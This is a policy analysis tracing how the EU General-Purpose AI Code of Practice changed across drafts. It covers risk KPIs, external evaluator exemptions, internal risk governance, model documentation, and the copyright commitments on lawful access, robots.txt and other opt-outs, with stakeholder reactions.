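The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of an international society of computing professionals, found that the second draft had taken up eight of its 12 earlier recommendations. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) repeated its main complaint that many measures still depended on how other companies deploy a model, although the Code addresses those who provide it. The unsigned industry paper on "key opportunities" made the same point.

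The committee wanted providers to define risk tiers by both likelihood and severity, as is common in operational and cyber risk management. This would make it easier to compare providers, who could otherwise define their tiers in quite different terms. But likelihood is difficult to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened, because there is no record of their frequency. With tiers based on capabilities, testers can at least check whether a model has the capabilities in question.

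For scientific rigour, the committee proposed that the Commission regularly examine criteria such as whether others can verify the findings and whether evaluators declare competing interests. These would be harder to manipulate than a percentage of tests. The committee also suggested a register of known violations in areas such as copyright and security, which organisations might keep for five years.

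In *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk* (2025), Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, called the second draft a significant improvement but criticised its ambiguous language and unclear deployment decisions. The criticism about deployment decisions fits Commitment 13, which required providers to write down their conditions for stopping but hardly limited what those conditions could be.

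### The third draft and the final rules

The third draft removed every KPI. The chairs wrote that the KPIs on evidence and evaluations were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet a target as written without achieving its purpose. They thought counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not be sufficient anyway. They also told participants not to expect KPIs in the final Code and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, according to the accompanying *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commitments document.

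This was the right decision for the percentages, but less clearly right for targets such as granting researchers access within 30 days, which a provider either meets or does not. The third draft gave researchers free API credits and cut the maximum wait before publication from 60 days to 30, but set no deadline for granting access.

The second draft also gave providers much of what they wanted on routine reviews. It dropped the fixed six-month re-evaluations and the separate check on whether a provider had followed its Framework. Providers would review the Framework's adequacy every 12 months or after a material change, and update a Model Report when something undermined its conclusions. The chairs also dropped the aim of a common scale for risk tiers, because it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways.

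From 2 November 2025, the draft would have required independent assessors to examine all the systemic risks that a provider had identified, unless the model was safely derived from an existing model or "similarly safe" to one. The comparison model needed a clean safety record, and must either have gone through the Code's risk process or have been on the market before 2 May 2025. The new model could not score higher than the comparison model on relevant benchmarks or have capabilities that it lacked.

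A near-copy would still be exempt under these rules, but the hacking model would need outside assessment of every identified risk, not just cyber offence. The provider could still go ahead if it found no qualified assessor, but it would have to account for the resulting uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It could also turn down an assessor who refused to protect confidential information. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because providers would find it harder to exclude themselves from a "critical mechanism" for scrutiny, although it thought the draft as a whole was much weaker than the first. But Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, found the role of external evaluations still unclear and warned that the Code could merely legitimise what companies already did.

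The final Code kept this basic approach. Its Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators unless the provider can show that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code, or cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The near-copy therefore remains exempt, but the hacking model is exempt only if its provider cannot appoint such an evaluator. The final Code also requires signatories to estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, which is close to what the ACM committee had wanted for the tiers.

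### Responsibility inside the company

The second draft's remaining governance commitments dealt with the provider's own organisation, and two of them changed considerably in the third draft. In the second draft, Commitment 17 set no fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents and told providers to concentrate on those that are easier to identify, such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The third draft set deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for breaches of fundamental-rights law. It also extended the period for keeping the records from 12 months to 36.

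In the second draft, Commitment 18 repeated the main duties of the EU's whistleblowing directive for companies with more than 50 employees. The third draft reduced this to a ban on retaliation and an annual reminder of any AI Office mailbox for reports, because restating a directive in different words could create legal confusion. The ban also covered smaller companies, however.

Commitment 14 dealt with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. For large providers, its indicators described a chief risk officer or equivalent, a board-level committee such as one for audit or risk, and an internal audit team reporting to the board. SMEs could give the main task to one executive. The chairs later explained that they had not intended these indicators to be compulsory, although some readers had taken them that way. The third draft described functions that a company must cover, and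 accepted several existing risk-management standards as ways to show compliance.

The final Code kept these functions in Commitment 8. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must describe this allocation in their Frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The final Code also requires providers to promote a healthy risk culture, which the second draft had only encouraged.

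The Commission's study, published more than a year after the final Code, concentrates on the division of responsibilities because it found the greatest need for clarification there. It interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist as guidance. The second draft had been more specific about posts and committees, and providers had called that too prescriptive.

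## Documentation and copyright duties for all providers

The second draft sets two commitments for all providers, one on documentation (Commitment 1) and one on copyright (Commitment 2). The copyright commitment drew far more opposition. Rightsholders, providers and civil society groups all objected to it, often for opposite reasons.

### Who sees what

Commitment 1 of the second draft consisted mostly of a long table, with ticks in two columns showing who would receive each item.

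| Recipient | Examples |
|---|---|
| Authorities on request, and companies building on the model | Total number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the number active in use; methods of acquiring data, such as web crawling, licensing or user data; licence; acceptable use policy |
| Authorities only, on request | Share of the data from each source; names of web crawlers; number and location of people employed to create or label data; computing power, energy and estimated emissions of training; all tests and their results |
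| Companies building on the model only | Hardware and software that the model needs, with version numbers |

None of this had to be public. The draft only encouraged signatories to consider publishing some or all of it.

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption from Commitment 1, providers had to let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information.

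The unsigned industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* proposed removing several documentation items as possible trade secrets, including each step of training and any departure from standard architecture. But under the draft, providers would have given those items only to authorities, which have a legal duty of confidentiality. The parameter count would have been a better example, because providers would also have given it to companies building on the model, some of which may be competitors.

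The final Code addressed this with the form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), under which only the AI Office receives the precise parameter count. If a model has 73 billion parameters, national authorities and companies building on it learn only that the number is between 50 and 100 billion. Training energy is still reported only to authorities, but the final *Model Documentation Form* no longer asks for emissions, the location of the hardware or the number of data workers. It also has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 requires the documentation to include them. Providers of systemic-risk models must document their evaluations under another chapter, but other providers could complete the whole form without reporting any results.

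Other changes made the duties more precise. When the AI Office requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Companies building on a model can request further information they need. The provider must normally answer within 14 days, whereas the second draft set no deadline.

### The copyright exception and the opt-out

Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) makes an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to extract information. The exception applies only if the works are "lawfully accessible" and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine them. For content on the open web, a machine-readable notice is an appropriate way to reserve this right.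 Rightsholders cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research.

The AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs from data mining, and Recital 106 extends this to models trained outside the EU. For example, a provider may mine a newspaper's free articles until the newspaper opts out, after which the provider needs a licence. The provider may not bypass a paywall to reach the archive, even if the newspaper has not opted out.

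The Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether the exception covers the training of large language models. The question arose in a Hungarian case about news articles and Google's chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court that the questions on training were hypothetical and so inadmissible, but analysed them anyway. Szpunar found that copying for training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders. The opinion favours the providers but does not bind the Court.

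### What Commitment 2 required

These measures drew most of the dispute:

- Measure 2.3, third-party datasets: a provider acquiring a private dataset had to seek assurances about copyright from the seller and check that they were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, which would be the usual case for public datasets, it had to study the description and random samples. It did not have to check every work.
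- Measure 2.4, lawful access: it had to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to the works it mined.
- Measure 2.5, piracy: it had to take reasonable steps to keep its crawlers off widely known sites that offer infringing content on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate use.
- Measure 2.6, robots.txt: its crawlers had to obey this file, in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone.
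- Measure 2.7, other opt-outs: it had to make best efforts, in proportion to its size, to respect other machine-readable signals.
- Measure 2.9, copying in output: it had to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, where a model learns some training examples so closely that it can reproduce them.
- Measure 2.11, complaints: it had to name a contact and accept complaints about the unauthorised use of specific works in training.

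Some of these duties were stricter than those in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which had only encouraged providers to avoid overfitting and to accept complaints. But the first draft was stricter on lawful access, which signatories would "ensure" without qualification. It had also suggested using the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List to exclude pirated sources, but the second draft deleted the reference.

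The biggest deletion concerned companies that build products on providers' models. The first draft required all but the smallest providers to take reasonable measures against infringing output from those products. It also encouraged them to supply a model only to companies that promised to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, objected that such promises would in effect require output filters. The second draft dropped the promises, and Measure 2.10 instead required providers to ban infringing uses in their terms.

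The second draft gave SMEs less relief from the copyright duties than the debate suggested. It exempted them from accepting complaints and from seven of the 16 KPIs on copyright. They therefore still had to make efforts to ensure lawful access, but did not have to document those efforts.

### Lawful access: too weak or too strict?

On 27 January 2025, IFPI Czech Republic's *Coalition of creators and rightsholders raise concerns about the Second Draft* (2025) announced a joint letter to Virkkunen from 16 signatories representing film producers, publishers, record companies, picture agencies and others. They wrote that the draft moved further from the Act's aims on copyright and transparency, and that they could not support the process without substantial improvements.

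Measure 2.4 was among the rightsholders' main complaints. They argued that the directive requires lawful access, while the measure requires only an attempt at it. Suppose a provider takes sensible precautions, but its crawler still copies a novel from a website that looks legitimate but had no right to publish it. On the rightsholders' reading, the provider would have kept its commitment under the Code but could not rely on the directive's exception.

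In *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, COMMUNIA read the same words the opposite way, saying that a provider can arguably meet the directive's condition just by not using illegal means to access a work. The provider in the example has already done that. Having to investigate its sources as well would add a new burden and make the exception narrower than the legislature made it.

Rightsholders took "lawfully accessible" to depend on whether the copy was lawfully available at its source, while COMMUNIA took it to depend on how the provider accessed the copy. COMMUNIA also pointed out that only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning, and that a code under the AI Act should not add its own interpretation of copyright law. It seems right that the drafters should have left the term alone.

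The rightsholders' fear was somewhat exaggerated, because the draft left copyright law intact and the novelist could still sue. But the AI Office would have had less reason to act against a provider that had made the promised efforts, which would have hurt authors who cannot afford a lawsuit.

The letter made a similar complaint about Measure 2.3, warning that "flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers outside the EU could wrongly free providers from liability. It also incorrectly suggested that the draft excused SMEs from having a copyright policy at all.

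Providers objected to both measures for the opposite reason. The *Key opportunities* paper proposed deleting 2.3 and 2.4 on the grounds that they would reverse the burden of proof by making providers prove their compliance. This claim was also overstated, since under the draft providers would document reasonable efforts, not prove that each work was lawful.

### Why robots.txt was not enough

COMMUNIA and the rightsholders both objected that the draft fully committed providers to following robots.txt but required only best efforts to honour other kinds of opt-out. The directive does not rank opt-outs in this way.

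A website's operator controls its robots.txt file but may not hold the rights to the works on the site. If a photographer licenses a picture to a magazine, the magazine decides what its robots.txt file contains. The photographer can put a reservation in the picture's metadata, which travels with the file, but the draft gave that signal weaker protection. Music and film rightsholders have the same difficulty because their works mostly reach the public through other companies' platforms. According to the joint letter, a site must also block each crawler separately.

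According to COMMUNIA, the chair answered that providers could fully commit only to robots.txt because it was the only technical solution in large-scale use. This was reasonable for early 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists several competing alternatives, including TDMRep, TDM·AI, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, and a provider could hardly promise to obey every signal anyone might invent. But the chair's answer does not justify requiring only best efforts for a later standard too, which was COMMUNIA's main point.

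### What survived

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged the 11 copyright measures into six, and the final Code has five.

| Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Publish a summary of the copyright policy | Softened: only encouraged | Only encouraged |
| 2.3 Check third-party datasets | Softened: try to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | Dropped |
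| 2.4 Efforts to ensure lawful access | Replaced: do not circumvent paywalls and similar barriers | Kept from third draft |
| 2.5 Avoid widely known piracy sites | Narrowed: reasonable efforts to avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as such | Firm commitment, for sites on official lists |
| 2.6 Obey robots.txt | Kept | Kept |
| 2.7 Best efforts on other opt-outs | Kept, for certain protocols | Firm commitment, for certain protocols |
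| 2.8 Publish information on crawlers and opt-outs | Softened: help rightsholders obtain it | Publication restored |
| 2.9 Prevent overfitting | Softened: reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Replaced: technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content |
| 2.10 Ban infringing uses | Kept, except for open-source models | Kept; open-source providers warn users instead |
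| 2.11 Accept complaints about use of works | Changed: complaints about breaches of the Code; SMEs included | Kept, with a duty to act within a reasonable time |

The replacement for Measure 2.4 is close to COMMUNIA's reading of the directive, because it prohibits only certain ways of accessing content. The provider that copied the pirated novel complies if the site had no access barrier and was not on an official piracy list. COMMUNIA welcomed the change in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

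Large providers called the term "overfitting" vague and said that models need some overfitting to perform well, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). COMMUNIA worried that the draft treated similar output as if it always infringed copyright. Imitating an artist's style does not infringe copyright, and a parody may be lawful. The third draft's term, "memorisation", was narrower, but the chair gave its lack of a legal definition as a reason to reconsider it. The final wording avoids both terms and covers only output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner".

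The loss of Measure 2.3, on dataset checks, matters most. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that every group of stakeholders had criticised these checks. The final rules on opt-outs cover only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. A provider that downloads a ready-made dataset therefore does not commit under the Code to checking whether the compiler respected opt-outs, although copyright law still applies to what the provider does with the data.

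The final version dropped the commitment to publish a summary of the copyright policy, but signatories still commit to making information about their crawlers public and to notifying rightsholders of updates. COMMUNIA was therefore only partly right when it also wrote that all public disclosure commitments had been dropped. The commitment on complaints became narrower. A photographer can still complain that a crawler ignored an opt-out, but signatories no longer commit to considering a complaint that they used a picture without permission.

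Neither side was happy with this direction. *From Bad to Worse* (2025), by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, said the third draft overwhelmingly favoured AI developers. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the same draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

Rightsholders can learn more from the public summary of training content, which the Act requires separately. During consultations on the summary's template, providers opposed naming any scraped domains, while rightsholders and civil society wanted a complete list. The European Commission settled on the top 10 percent of domains, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). SMEs list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A photographer whose work appears only on small websites may still not find out whether it was used for training.

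### Which opt-outs count

The final Code's firm commitment on other opt-outs covers only protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted and widely used protocols that rightsholders and providers agree on in an EU process. The Commission consulted on candidate protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, as CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reported. In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the Commission said the process was still under way. Until that process produces a list, the firm commitment covers the photographer's metadata only if a standards body has adopted the protocol behind it.

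Industry has resisted a long list of opt-outs. In *Copyright & AI*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, Wham (2026) warned in September against mandating "ineffective" opt-outs that would make AI development harder and more expensive, and preferred international standards.

The courts may also change which opt-outs are binding, since a stricter test for machine readability would leave fewer of them valid. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that automated systems must be able to reliably find, interpret and apply a machine-readable opt-out. Garrigues noted that the case was under review at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

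The Commission is also studying a central registry that would identify works by their digital fingerprints, so that an opt-out would no longer depend on where a copy appears. It is also reviewing the directive, and a consultation that included AI's use of protected works was open until 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).
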